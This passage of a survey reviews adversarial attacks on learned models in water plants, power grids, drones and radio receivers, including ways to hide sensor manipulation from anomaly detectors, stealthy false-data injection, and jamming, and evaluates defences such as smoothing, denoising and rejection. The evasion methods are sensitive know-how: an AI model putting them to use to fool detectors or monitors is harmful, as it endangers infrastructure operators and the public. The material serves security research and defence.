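Erba and colleagues tested their attacks on a simulated water network with 43 sensors and on recordings from 82 sensors in WADI, a physical water-distribution testbed in Singapore. In both, the attacker changes the reported readings to hide manipulation of the plant that is already under way. Without this concealment, the detector's recall, the share of time steps under attack that it flagged, was 0.60 for the simulated network and 0.68 for WADI.

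The simplest trick is to replay readings from the same hour a few days earlier. An attacker who controlled every sensor cut recall to 0 and 0.07 this way. In the main test on the simulated network, replaying only some sensors raised recall because the old readings did not fit the current ones, and recall fell only when the attacker replayed about 40 of the 43. The result depends on which sensors the attacker controls, since replaying just those connected to one controller cut recall to 0.36. Replay also did poorly in the radio fingerprinting experiment by Restuccia and colleagues, but there the recording had passed through two channels.

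Erba and colleagues then designed two attacks that keep the readings consistent. A white-box attacker finds the reading with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from its normal range, keeps one that lowers the error, and repeats. On the WADI recordings, changing 4 of the 82 sensors this way cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. A black-box attacker trains an autoencoder on intercepted normal readings and passes the suspicious readings through it, which makes them look more normal. This attacker never queries the detector, because a failed attempt could raise an alarm. When the attacker controlled all the sensors, the black-box attack cut recall on WADI to 0.31. On the simulated network, it also worked against detectors that used two other kinds of neural network.

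The researchers also ran both attacks live on the WADI testbed. They manipulated the plant in five ways, for 1 to 22 minutes each. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when they were. The attacker could change every sensor in these tests, so a plain replay might have worked too. The result with only four sensors comes from recorded data rather than a live test.

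A similar attack worked on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Zizzo and colleagues changed an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors to hide real attacks from a neural network that forecasts the next readings. Some of the weakness comes from the learned model. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) explains that a large network may generalise so well that it reconstructs manipulated readings with little error, which keeps the residual small.

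### How much physical rules cost an attacker

Explicit rules also have gaps. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) automatically extracted rules like those in the tank example from recordings of normal operation. They tested the rules on the SWaT dataset, which *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes as seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 36 attacks. In one attack, a level reading falls by a millimetre a second while the flow meters show the tank filling, which breaks the mass-balance rule.

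Nijsse and colleagues divided the recording into 35 attacks and counted an attack as covered if more than 1% of its time steps broke a rule. Five rules covered 12 attacks, and nine rules covered 20. The figure of 20 is probably optimistic, because the researchers loosened their criteria for accepting rules after the first five had missed a ten-hour attack. At WADI, where meters don't record all the water that consumers use, the rules covered 3 of 14 attacks.

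The same study measured how much the rules limit an attacker who poisons a detector's training data. Ten simulated plants, all based on the SWaT recording, trained a shared detector, and three of them labelled recorded attacks as normal. With ordinary averaging of the plants' contributions, the detector's recall on those attacks fell by 11.7 percentage points. Overall accuracy hardly changed when attackers made the detector miss a few attacks, so an operator who watched only accuracy might not have noticed. When the attackers had to adjust their data to obey the rules, the damage fell by about half.

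This estimate depends on the attacker's method, and a better attacker might lose less. The attackers could change continuous readings but not whether a pump appeared to be on or off, the change that completed the deception in the tank example. Their correction procedure was also approximate, and in one batch it produced a flow reading of −62 cubic metres an hour. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) similarly reports that such constraints offer significant resistance to attacks that ignore them. Attacks that take the constraints into account can still succeed, as Sheatsley and colleagues found for network traffic.

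### Changes that leave the residual alone

A detector can catch random errors well and still miss a designed one, much as a radio classifier can withstand noise but fail against a computed perturbation. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) studied this with recordings from 17 sensors on a hydraulic rig. A model uses the readings to judge the condition of parts such as the cooler and the pump, while a detector checks whether the readings are consistent with each other. The attacker can rescale and shift the readings of a few sensors and wants to make a worn part look healthier than it is.

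If the attacker controls eight numbers and the detector checks only four combinations of them, at least four independent directions of change leave all the checks unaffected, at least for small changes. The detector fails when one of these directions also changes the model's judgement. A detector with eight checks flagged 82.8% of random errors in single sensors, but it was blind, to a first approximation, in 64.7% of the cases the researchers examined. Each case combined one to four sensors with one part to judge. A detector that used all 85 of its features had no exact blind spot.

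A blind spot doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because larger changes can still move the residual. Chebolu and colleagues searched for complete attacks in 680 new cases and found 94 that made a part look healthier without raising an alarm. They also tested two neural-network detectors, GDN and TranAD. Neither had an exact blind spot, but 24 to 39 of 128 combinations of sensors and parts were still vulnerable in each test.

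Engineers knew about this problem in power grids before they used neural networks there. A grid operator estimates the state x of the network, such as the voltage angles at its nodes, from measurements z that are approximately H x. The matrix H depends on how the grid is wired. If x̂ is the estimate, the residual is z − H x̂. Chebolu and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (not the team that built RAFA), who showed that an attacker who knows H can add H c to the measurements for any false shift c. The estimate then becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

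z + H c − H (x̂ + c) = z − H x̂

which is exactly the old one. No threshold, however strict, would reveal the change.

Recent work reduces what the attacker has to know or keeps computed perturbations physically consistent. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attack that uses learned relations between power and voltage, instead of full knowledge of the grid, to coordinate changes in the readings the attacker controls. These relations only approximate the grid's full equations, so some inconsistency can remain. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes an attack that limits projected gradient descent to physically consistent changes, because detectors reject the others.

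### False readings and learned controllers

A false reading can make any controller act wrongly, as in the earlier example of a tank held 5 centimetres too low. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* gives a more dangerous case, in which a falsely low water-level reading starts a pump and risks an overflow. The same thing would happen under a simple rule that starts the pump when the reading is below a fixed level.

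A learned controller adds a separate risk if a change too small to meaningfully affect a conventional controller makes the learned one choose a very different action. As with learned radio controllers, measuring that risk would require testing both kinds of controller against the same attack.

According to *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), voltage controllers that use deep reinforcement learning are highly vulnerable to attacks and measurement errors. The paper models an attacker who can replace the grid's true state with any state in a permitted set, typically all those within a certain ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. Image research uses this kind of limit, but it fits a power grid less well. It permits small changes that a detector might catch because they contradict the grid's equations, and it excludes large changes that are consistent with those equations.

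### Cameras, lasers and satellite navigation

Attacks on cameras can use methods from image research almost unchanged. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri note in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that vehicles use general-purpose vision models and inherit their weaknesses. An attacker can compute a pattern with the usual gradient methods, averaging over many distances and viewing angles, and then print it. This is rarely possible with process sensors, because the attacker may control only a few readings, must keep them consistent with the rest, and needs new values before each sample.

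An attack that fools a vehicle's camera-based model may still not affect the vehicle. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a person at a constant distance. A neural network draws a box around the person in each video frame, and a conventional controller moves the drone forwards when the box shrinks and backwards when it grows. The attacker opens an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the network draw the box too small, so the drone approaches.

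Feedback makes this attack harder than one on a single picture, because the person looks larger as the drone approaches. Suppose the person is 100 pixels tall at the drone's usual distance of 10 metres. If the pattern always halves the height of the box, the drone stops at 5 metres, where the person is 200 pixels tall and the box is 100. To bring the drone to 2 metres, where the person is 500 pixels tall, the pattern has to shrink the box to a fifth of the person's height. Xie and colleagues therefore designed the pattern to keep drawing the drone closer as the umbrella grows larger in the picture.

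They tested the umbrella outside the simulator on a drone they had built, whose tracking network they knew fully. The attack always brought the drone close enough for the attacker to capture it, attack its sensors or make it crash. They then used the umbrella against three commercial drones whose networks they did not know, and demonstrated captures and crashes. The failure was in the learned tracker, since the distance controller responded correctly to the bounding box it received. A separate distance sensor might have stopped the approach.

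Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. They stress that an error in one component causes harm only if it survives the later stages, including sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. For example, an attacker can create a ghost vehicle by firing laser pulses at a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. A ghost within 5 metres could make a car brake hard, but is difficult to create on modern scanners. They judge a moving ghost farther away to be more feasible, because the car's prediction software may then predict a collision.

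Some of these attacks don't depend on a neural network. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used lasers to create false distance readings in systems that find a vehicle's position by matching LiDAR scans to a map. This matching is largely a geometric calculation, so false distances would distort the result whether or not the vehicle used machine learning elsewhere. In experiments with real ground vehicles, the attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular algorithms. Such an error could take a car off the road if its other sensors did not correct it.

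Satellite navigation is similar to the water tank. A drone can check its GPS position against its motion sensors, so a false position that jumps sideways without a matching acceleration looks suspicious. In *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025), the attacker attaches a device with its own motion sensor to the vehicle and uses its measurements to make the false positions match the vehicle's real movements. The test sends these positions to the flight controller over a telemetry radio instead of imitating satellite signals, so it tests the consistency check but avoids the difficulties of real GPS spoofing.

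### Interrupting a control link

An attacker can also cause a crash by blocking communication, without falsifying anything. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) used deep Q-learning to train an attacker that blocks the link between a controller and a machine for short periods, choosing when to block it and for how long. During each interruption, the machine keeps carrying out the last command it received. Training rewards the attacker for making the machine less stable and for causing a crash, and penalizes it for the time it spends blocking.

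All the experiments were simulations of three machines: a pendulum balanced upright, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moved only in a vertical plane. The attacker faced four controllers for each machine. One was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a conventional controller that engineers calculate from the equations of motion. The other three were learned. They chose each command and, to save communication, how long to wait before sending the next one. They also had a conventional controller as a backup.

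The main measure is jam-time-per-failure, the total time the attacker blocks the link in an episode, averaged over the episodes that end in a crash. If the jammer transmits at constant power, this is proportional to the energy it uses per crash. The measure excludes the gaps between interruptions, so it can be shorter than the time to the crash. It also excludes episodes without a crash, so it has to be read together with the crash rate. The table gives the results for the quadrotor, in seconds. "Greedy" is an attacker that blocks the link whenever doing so would make the quadrotor less stable at the next moment.

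| Controller | Average time between updates | Fixed bursts | Greedy | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 0.040 | 1.994 | 2.074 | 0.755 |
| Learned, frequent updates | 0.108 | 0.602 | 1.558 | 1.068 |
| Learned, fewer updates | 0.206 | 0.637 | 1.846 | 1.237 |
| Learned, fewest updates | 0.257 | 0.920 | 1.830 | 0.654 |

The trained attacker crashed every controller on all three machines in every episode, while the greedy attacker crashed the quadrotor's LQR controller in only 58% of episodes. But training did not always find the attack that needed the least time, since simple fixed bursts needed about half as much against two of the learned controllers.

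Fixed bursts did much more harm to the learned controllers than to LQR. They never crashed the LQR controller for the cart and pole, and crashed the one for the pendulum in only 3% of episodes, but they crashed every learned controller for both machines in every episode. Learning may not be the cause, because the learned controllers also sent commands less often and so may have been slower to recover after each burst. One of the learned cart controllers also dropped the pole in 31% of episodes without any attack. A conventional controller that sent commands as rarely as the learned ones would have been a better comparison.

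Part of the vulnerability depends on the machine, whichever controller it uses, because no controller can correct anything while the link is blocked. Haroon and colleagues used this to calculate the minimum blocking time needed to cause a crash. Let V be roughly the square of the machine's distance from balance. In a linear model, each blocked time step multiplies V by at most G². For the quadrotor, G is 1.26, so V grows by a factor of at most 1.59 per step. V must grow about ninefold before a crash, which takes at least five steps, or 0.2 seconds. The trained attacker needed nearly four times as long against LQR, partly because the bound assumes the worst possible direction of fall.

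The simulated attacker blocked the link perfectly and could observe the machine's state. In a further test on one learned quadrotor controller, attackers trained with noisy measurements, or with positions but no speeds, still crashed the drone every time, with 0.47 to 0.68 seconds of blocking. A real jammer would also need enough power at the receiver to block the link. Many drones don't depend on a radio link for balance. In the tracking drones that Xie and colleagues describe, an onboard flight controller keeps the aircraft stable, so blocking a remote link could interrupt navigation commands but not stabilization.

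## Tests of defences

Most defences tested on radio classifiers come from image research. These defences retrain the model, clean up its input, or reject inputs that look suspicious. A radio receiver also has options that an image classifier lacks, such as cancelling signals from the attacker's direction or moving to another frequency.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the defender attacks their own model and trains it to classify the attacked inputs correctly. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) tests this on the small modulation classifier that Sadeghi and Larsson had attacked. Training on strong perturbations helped against attacks of similar strength, but the retrained classifier could do worse than the original against much weaker attacks.

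One defence uses several classifiers, each trained for a different attack strength, and a network that estimates the strength and picks the matching classifier. The network identified the correct level out of four 72% of the time and was at most one level off 97% of the time. With good reception, the strongest attack cut the original classifier's accuracy to about 10%, close to the accuracy expected from guessing among eleven schemes, while the defended system got about 60% right. On clean signals, the defended system scored about 76%, slightly less than the original.

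These results are for single-step gradient attacks, the kind used in training. When the attacker switched to DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's output, the defence improved accuracy by only 8%. Retraining on DeepFool perturbations raised accuracy to 57%, but a defender can only do this for attacks they have anticipated.

The researchers say their attacker has perfect knowledge of the defender. In their procedure, however, the attacker steals the original network and the defender then retrains it, so the attack targets a classifier that is no longer in use. A better-informed attacker could also target the estimator and make a strong perturbation look like a clean signal.

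### Smoothing, and what its guarantee means in power

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against every attack below a certain size, including attacks not yet invented. The receiver makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and takes the most common answer. An attack shifts all the copies by the same amount. If that shift is small compared with the spread of the noise, the distributions of noisy copies with and without the attack mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much.

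Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each input number, pA the share of copies that give the winning answer, and pB the share that give the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The receiver can only estimate the two shares from a sample of copies. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between such guarantees and real security, describes using a cautious lower limit for pA and an upper limit for pB. The guarantee then holds with a chosen level of confidence.

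R limits the perturbation's total size, however the attacker distributes it. For images, a norm of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness steps in one pixel or 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels. For radio, the squared norm is the energy that reaches the receiver. If the input has W complex samples, the guarantee covers average attack powers up to R²/W. The smoothing noise has a power of 2σ² per sample, because it affects both I and Q. With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 2.33σ, so

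guaranteed attack power / smoothing-noise power = 2.33² / (2W)

For 128 samples, the guarantee covers perturbations with up to about 1/47 of the smoothing noise's power (−17 dB). If the noise is 10 dB weaker than the signal, the perturbation must therefore be at least 27 dB weaker than the signal. For a perturbation to arrive that weak in free space, an attacker with the same transmit power as the legitimate transmitter would have to be about 22 times as far from the receiver. RAFA's attack on the channel predictor and Magmaw's perturbations were much stronger, at 10 to 20 dB weaker than the signal.

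More smoothing noise extends the guarantee but makes the signal harder to classify. A longer input weakens the guarantee relative to the noise, for the same reason that it helps the attacker in the linear argument. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler consider such guarantees of limited use in wireless systems because a defender can rarely set a meaningful limit on the attacker's perturbation.

Kim and colleagues tested smoothing on their modulation classifier. Adding a little noise to the training signals made the classifier more accurate at every attack power they tried, partly because the extra examples made up for a small training set. Too much noise made it less accurate. At test time, the receiver classified 20 noisy copies of each signal and gave no answer if the vote was too close. In one example, it classified 14 copies of an attacked 64-QAM signal correctly and 6 as 16-QAM. Fair coin tosses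 would produce a split at least that uneven 11.5% of the time, so the receiver, which required 95% confidence, abstained. In another example, it classified all 20 copies correctly.

The answer that wins this vote would probably also win with more copies, but it may still be wrong. Even when 20 copies agree, the receiver can be 95% confident only that pA is above 0.86. At that value, the formula covers only perturbations about 23 dB weaker than the smoothing noise, which was a small addition to the noise already in the signal.

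In *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) improved randomized smoothing by passing the radio signals through a low-pass filter. In a public dataset, the clean signals had most of their energy at low frequencies, while computed perturbations were spread more widely. Training on the filtered signals raised accuracy under two gradient attacks by 20% on average. For single-sideband AM, though, the filter removed far more of the signal (9.8 dB) than of the perturbation (3.0 dB). An attacker who knew about the filter could also keep the perturbation at low frequencies. This might defeat the filter's extra protection, though the smoothing guarantee would still hold.

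### Denoising

A denoiser tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the signal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on mixtures of the form

t · (clean signal) + (1 − t) · (random noise)

with t between 0 and 1, so that it learned to recover the clean signal. In use, the receiver feeds the incoming signal to the network together with a fixed value of t, which sets how much noise the network tries to remove. A low value removes more of the perturbation but also damages the signal.

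The test used 24 modulation schemes at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. With t = 0.85, the classifier got 70.0% of clean signals right, and its accuracy under projected gradient descent fell from 42.3% to 37.1% as the attack became stronger. Raising t to 0.9 increased accuracy on clean signals to 80.4% but reduced it under this attack. With t = 0.85, the denoiser was about six or seven percentage points more accurate under projected gradient descent than an adversarially trained classifier, a relative improvement of at least a fifth. Against DeepFool, the denoiser's accuracy was 60%, compared with 30% for the adversarially trained classifier.

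The results suggest that the attacker computed the perturbations on the classifier alone and ignored the denoiser. At the lowest strength, AutoAttack, a set of four methods designed to expose weak defences, left accuracy at 46.7%, higher than plain projected gradient descent did. The most damaging attack, which cut accuracy to 22.8% at the highest strength, was a variant known for perturbations that transfer well between models. Transfer matters most when the attacker has computed the perturbation on a different system from the one under attack. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker with a copy could also follow gradients through it, but the paper describes no such attack.

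Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler tested an older denoiser, an autoencoder that earlier researchers had proposed for radio signals. It did poorly even against attackers who did not adapt to it. Accuracy was about 50% under the weakest attack and fell to nearly 10% under stronger ones.

### Rejecting doubtful inputs

In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) replaced the classifier's last layers with a support vector machine, which scores each modulation scheme by how close the signal's features are to those of training examples. If the highest score is below a threshold, the system rejects the signal instead of classifying it.

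The attacker knew about the defence, which made this test fairer than most. The researchers computed universal perturbations through the whole system, and a perturbation succeeded only if the signal both got a wrong label and passed the threshold. When the perturbation had as much power as the noise, the defended system was almost 20% more accurate than the undefended network. However, the attack followed a single gradient direction for each signal. The scores flatten out far from the training examples, so gradient masking may explain part of the improvement.

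The threshold also rejected 10% of the clean signals that the system would have classified correctly. A surveillance receiver can wait for the next stretch of signal, but one that relies on the classification to decode data may lose a block of it. An attacker who only wants to interrupt service could try to trigger rejections.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several models in the hope that one perturbation won't fool them all. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler combined six classifiers, three using I and Q samples and three using the signal's frequencies. With good reception, the ensemble was right nearly 50% of the time under a weak attack, compared with over 60% for their adversarial training.

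*ROME* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defends a receiver that identifies the object in a picture directly from the radio symbols that a neural transmitter sends. Without a defence, perturbations 7 dB weaker than the signal cut the receiver's accuracy on ten classes to 10%, no better than guessing. ROME combines one ordinary classifier with three trained against progressively stronger attacks. A detector estimates the attack's power and weights the four classifiers' answers accordingly. Near the border between two power levels, it gives weight to both neighbouring classifiers, so misjudging the level does little harm.

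In the hardest test, the attacker knew every model and trained a perturbation generator to fool the classifiers and the detector together. The detector still identified the power level 62% of the time on colour pictures. The system's accuracy fell noticeably for perturbations 4 to 9 dB below the signal, but it still adapted to different attack powers. In simulated fading, the detector became less accurate, but the system still performed well because fading also weakened the attack. Tests over a difficult channel may therefore overstate how much protection a defence provides.

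### Antennas and frequency hopping

A receiver with two antennas can remove an attacker's signal whatever its design. Suppose the legitimate signal x reaches the antennas through channels h₁ and h₂, and the attacker's signal d through g₁ and g₂. Leaving out noise, the receiver calculates

g₂y₁ − g₁y₂ = (g₂h₁ − g₁h₂) x

and d disappears. The receiver doesn't have to recognise the perturbation, but it does need the ratio of g₁ to g₂. If its estimate of the ratio is 10% off, about 1% of the attacker's power remains, a reduction of 20 dB. The method fails if both signals arrive through proportional channels, for example along a single path from the same direction, because the legitimate signal then cancels as well. An attacker who transmits only at the same time as the legitimate transmitter also makes the ratio harder to measure.

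In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver switch between frequencies in a secret order, so an attacker has to guess where to transmit. With 50 frequencies, an attacker who stays on one hits 2% of the transmissions, and one who covers all 50 has 17 dB less power on each. Hopping should weaken a computed attack more than it weakens plain jamming, because the attacker's channel is different on each frequency and a perturbation designed for one may arrive at another with the wrong phase. Hopping gives little protection against an attacker who can detect each hop and respond before the next. Surveillance receivers can't use it because they don't control the transmitter.

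Both methods are long-established defences against jamming. The *White Paper on Physical Layer Security* (IEEE Focus Group on Physical Layer Security, 2026) recommends them but warns that no method can prevent jamming entirely. It also lists a sharp drop in the signal-to-noise ratio as a warning sign, but a computed perturbation may not cause such a drop. If the signal is 15 dB above the noise, a perturbation 20 dB below the signal lowers the ratio by only 1.2 dB.

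### Pilots, second receivers and fallback

A receiver can also use pilots to look for interference. If it receives the same pilot twice in quick succession, the two channel estimates should differ only by noise. But if an attacker adds the same signal to both pilots, the channel appears to change from h to h + g d in both estimates, so they still agree. The attack on power-grid measurements described earlier avoids detection in the same way.

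Secret pilots would close this gap. If the transmitter randomly reverses some pilots in a pattern that only it and the receiver know, the receiver can undo the reversals, which scrambles the attacker's contribution. Averaging over 16 such pilots cuts the attack's power in the estimate by about 12 dB, and the variation between pilots reveals that something is wrong. Wi-Fi's preamble is public, so this would require a change to the standard. The IEEE group describes a similar idea for positioning signals, where the transmitter adds small changes set by a secret key and the receiver checks for them.

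A second receiver can check the first by comparing their outputs, which forces the attacker to design one perturbation that works over both channels. In simulations, Kim and colleagues found that such perturbations worked best when the attacker gave more weight to the receiver with the weaker channel. The check is therefore strongest if the second receiver never transmits, because the attacker then has no signal from which to estimate that receiver's channel.

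A fallback algorithm limits the damage when the learned model fails. For example, data blocks usually carry a checksum, and if a block from the neural receiver fails the check, the radio could run a conventional receiver on the same stored samples. This would help only if the attack harms the neural receiver more than the conventional one, and the simulations described earlier did not compare the two. The radio would also need a second receiver design, and every failed block would be delayed further.

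### Deliberate mistakes

Sagduyu and colleagues proposed spoiling the information that the attacker learns from. In their simulation, a base station uses a neural network to recognise a phone by its signal before granting it service. The attacker watches which signals the base station accepts and trains two networks. One produces imitations of the phone's signal, and the other learns to tell them from real ones, which helps the first improve. When the phone's signal was 3 dB above the noise, the base station accepted 90% of the imitations.

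The base station defends itself by deliberately refusing a few genuine requests. It picks the ones it is most confident about, because refusing those misleads the attacker most about the decision boundary. It never deliberately accepts an impostor. Deliberate refusals in 1% of all authentication decisions cut the attacker's success rate to 68.2%, and refusals in 5% cut it to 59.4%. Refusing more brought no further benefit.

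Normal service suffers little, since a refused phone can try again, but an attacker can also try again. If attempts were independent, an impostor with a 59.4% chance of getting in on each try would succeed within two tries about 84% of the time. A patient attacker might also notice that a phone refused once is accepted a moment later, and discard the refusal as a trick. The simulation didn't include such an attacker. The large effect of so few wrong examples is also surprising, because neural networks usually tolerate some errors in their training data.

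Sagduyu and colleagues suggest the same defence for spectrum sharing, where the base station would sometimes deliberately make the wrong decision about whether to transmit. Staying silent in an idle band only reduces throughput, but transmitting in a busy one interferes with the radar the system is supposed to protect. An operator could therefore probably use only deliberate errors that keep the station silent.

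### How convincing the tests are

| Defence | Effect on normal operation | Result under attack | Did the attack target the defence? | Attacker's channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step adversarial training | About 76% correct | About 60% correct, 10% without defence | No | None |
| Denoising | 70% correct | 37% to 42% correct under projected gradient descent | Apparently not | None |
| Rejection | Refuses 10% of signals it would get right | Almost 20% more accurate than without defence | Yes | None |
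| ROME | Needs four classifiers and a detector | Adapts to attack power, with a dip in the hardest case | In one of three cases | Simulated, some with fading |
| Deliberate errors | Refuses some genuine phones | 68% of imitations accepted instead of 90% | No | Simulated |

The most important requirement for such a test is that the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against the complete system, including any filter, denoiser or detector. Accuracy against an attacker who ignores the defence is a poor predictor of accuracy against one who knows about it. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler themselves note that stronger attacks have often defeated newly proposed defences.

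Some warning signs of a flawed test are visible without a new experiment. One is higher accuracy under a stronger attack than under a weaker one, as happened with the denoiser. An attack with unlimited power should also make any classifier fail, and if it doesn't, the attack is probably at fault. Test results should include accuracy on clean signals at each noise level, because a defence may reduce accuracy only slightly when reception is good but greatly near the edge of coverage.

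All five tests were simulations. Real transmission would make a fixed perturbation less effective, but it could also weaken the defence. A denoiser trained on simulated signals might remove an unfamiliar reflection as if it were part of an attack. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to transmit the same attack to defended and undefended receivers, and transmit noise of equal power for comparison.

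Some defences are too slow for some radios. A 5G network typically schedules data in slots of a millisecond or less. Plain adversarial training adds no running time, and cancelling a signal with two antennas takes a few multiplications per sample. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 33 microseconds per image for ROME on a powerful graphics card. This appears to include the transmitter's network, which together with a single classifier would take about 16 microseconds. An average can also leave out waiting time if the card processes many images at once.

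Smoothing is much slower. For 95% confidence that pA is at least 0.99, as in the earlier calculation, a receiver has to classify about 300 noisy copies of a signal and get the same answer each time. At ROME's 4.2 microseconds per classifier run, that takes about 1.25 milliseconds if the copies run one after another. This delay could be acceptable in a surveillance receiver, but probably not in a neural receiver in the main data path. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the denoiser trains in 1.2 hours on a graphics card, compared with 14.7 hours for adversarial training, but the radio still has to run an extra network on every signal. Plan2Cleanse is also too slow for the fastest network controllers.

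### Comparison with language models

Developers who use language models rely heavily on filters, which check prompts and answers for forbidden content, and permissions, which limit what the model can do. Requiring a person to approve each payment, for example, reduces the harm a successful prompt injection can do. For radio signals, rejection is roughly equivalent to this filtering, and limits on a controller's actions work much like permissions.

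Text has no equivalent of a power budget. An attacker can easily add a thousand words to a prompt, and a single "not" can reverse its meaning, so a guarantee for all texts within a small distance of the original would leave out most of the attacks that matter. In radio, a strong perturbation takes more energy and is easier to detect, so a receiver could combine a monitor that catches strong perturbations with a smoothing guarantee that covers weak ones. With the figures used above, however, the guarantee covers only perturbations at least 27 dB below the signal, and a perturbation 20 dB below the signal hardly changes the signal-to-noise ratio. A perturbation between those levels could fall outside the guarantee and still go undetected by the monitor.

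## Evidence from deployed networks, incidents and practitioners

An attack on a learned radio component matters to the public only if some network uses that component. As of late 2026, mobile networks use learned models commercially to decide how to transmit, but neural receivers, which decode incoming signals, are still being tested.

### What networks run in late 2026

Ericsson's link adaptation software is the learned component with the best evidence of wide use. It chooses the modulation scheme and the amount of error correction for each transmission. If a channel can carry 4 bits per symbol, a base station that sends 2 wastes half the capacity, and one that sends 6 loses nearly every data block. Conventional software chooses the rate using rules and fixed settings. Ericsson's model instead predicts the channel's capacity and picks the rate in real time, according to SoftBank (2026),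 a Japanese operator that tried it on its commercial 5G network.

Ericsson made the software available in the second quarter of 2026 as part of a subscription. Ericsson's *The RAN gets smarter* (2026) describes the subscription, which also covers learned beamforming and positioning. (RAN stands for radio access network, the part of a mobile network that includes the base stations.) Ericsson counts more than 15 "deployments and trials" together, so the figure doesn't show how many operators have the software in regular service.

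A better sign is an estimate by Ericsson's chief technology officer, Erik Ekudden, that about 60,000 network nodes run such software. IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* reports the estimate second-hand, from a conference in November 2026. It also cites the trade publication Light Reading, which reports the same number of base stations using learned link adaptation. Both figures probably come from Ericsson, but 60,000 base stations would be a very large number for a trial.

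The reported benefits vary. Ericsson (2026) announced in May that the feature raised downlink speeds by up to 15% in trials on T-Mobile's live traffic in the United States. SoftBank measured gains of up to about 50%, but they averaged about 10% across all its test locations. Ekudden gave a figure of 20% to 25%, and IEEE Techblog found no Ericsson document that reconciles this with Light Reading's figure of about 10%. SoftBank also evaluated "robustness and stability" but published figures only for speed and efficiency, and its announcement describes no test with an attacker.

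Other operators have tried similar features. Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial* describes a test of the same link adaptation in Madrid in July 2026. According to *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026), the Australian operator Optus reports gains in link adaptation and coverage prediction on its live network, while SK Telecom finds it hard to extend such features across equipment from several suppliers. AT&T and Verizon also report gains, according to *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test* (Tomás, 2026).

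Learned processing of received signals is at an earlier stage. In two laboratories, Deutsche Telekom, Nokia and NVIDIA used a model to estimate the channel from phone to base station and measured uplink speeds 10% to 15% higher. *Elisa and Deutsche Telekom Partner with Nokia and NVIDIA on AI-RAN* (Baburajan, 2026) reports that field trials are still to come.

NVIDIA calls its own neural receiver a research prototype, and RF Wireless World's *Nokia & R&S Test AI-Powered 6G Receiver* (2025) describes Nokia's as a proof of concept. *From Lab to Field*, by the company DeepSig, however, reports over-the-air tests with the Vietnamese operator Viettel and others, in which neural receivers ran inside the hardware of full-size base stations. It reports that uplink speeds at the edge of a cell rose as much as two to three times in some cases.

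The label "AI-RAN" can make deployment look more advanced than it is, because it also covers networks that merely share their computers with AI applications. In a live-network trial, the Finnish operator Elisa ran phone calls, mobile data and video analysis on the same processors. This use of the hardware is new but doesn't require a learned model in the radio link. Elisa plans to validate the system in its commercial network in 2027, when Nokia expects its first commercial release (Fierce Network, *MWC 2026*, 2026). In October, Nokia's chief executive said that commercial deployment was near (Tomás, *Nokia says AI-RAN nears commercial deployment as radio networks grow 10%*, 2026). In late November, T-Mobile was still announcing another test (de Looper, *T-Mobile teases world's first AI-RAN test before year-end*, 2026).

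Vendors also want AI agents, which typically rely on language models, to run networks. *Ericsson makes AI agents core to its OSS/BSS stack* (de Looper, 2026) describes a blueprint in which an operator states a goal and agents make the necessary changes to prices and the network. The blueprint is a design and doesn't show that any operator has handed control to agents.

| Learned component | Most advanced stage reported | Example |
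|---|---|---|
| Link adaptation | Commercial service | About 60,000 nodes, by Ericsson's estimate |
| Beamforming and positioning | On sale | Ericsson's subscription |
| Coverage prediction | Use on a live network | Optus |
| Drone detection from radio reflections | Live demonstrations, with pilots planned for 2027 | Ericsson |
| Neural receivers | Field tests | DeepSig and Viettel |
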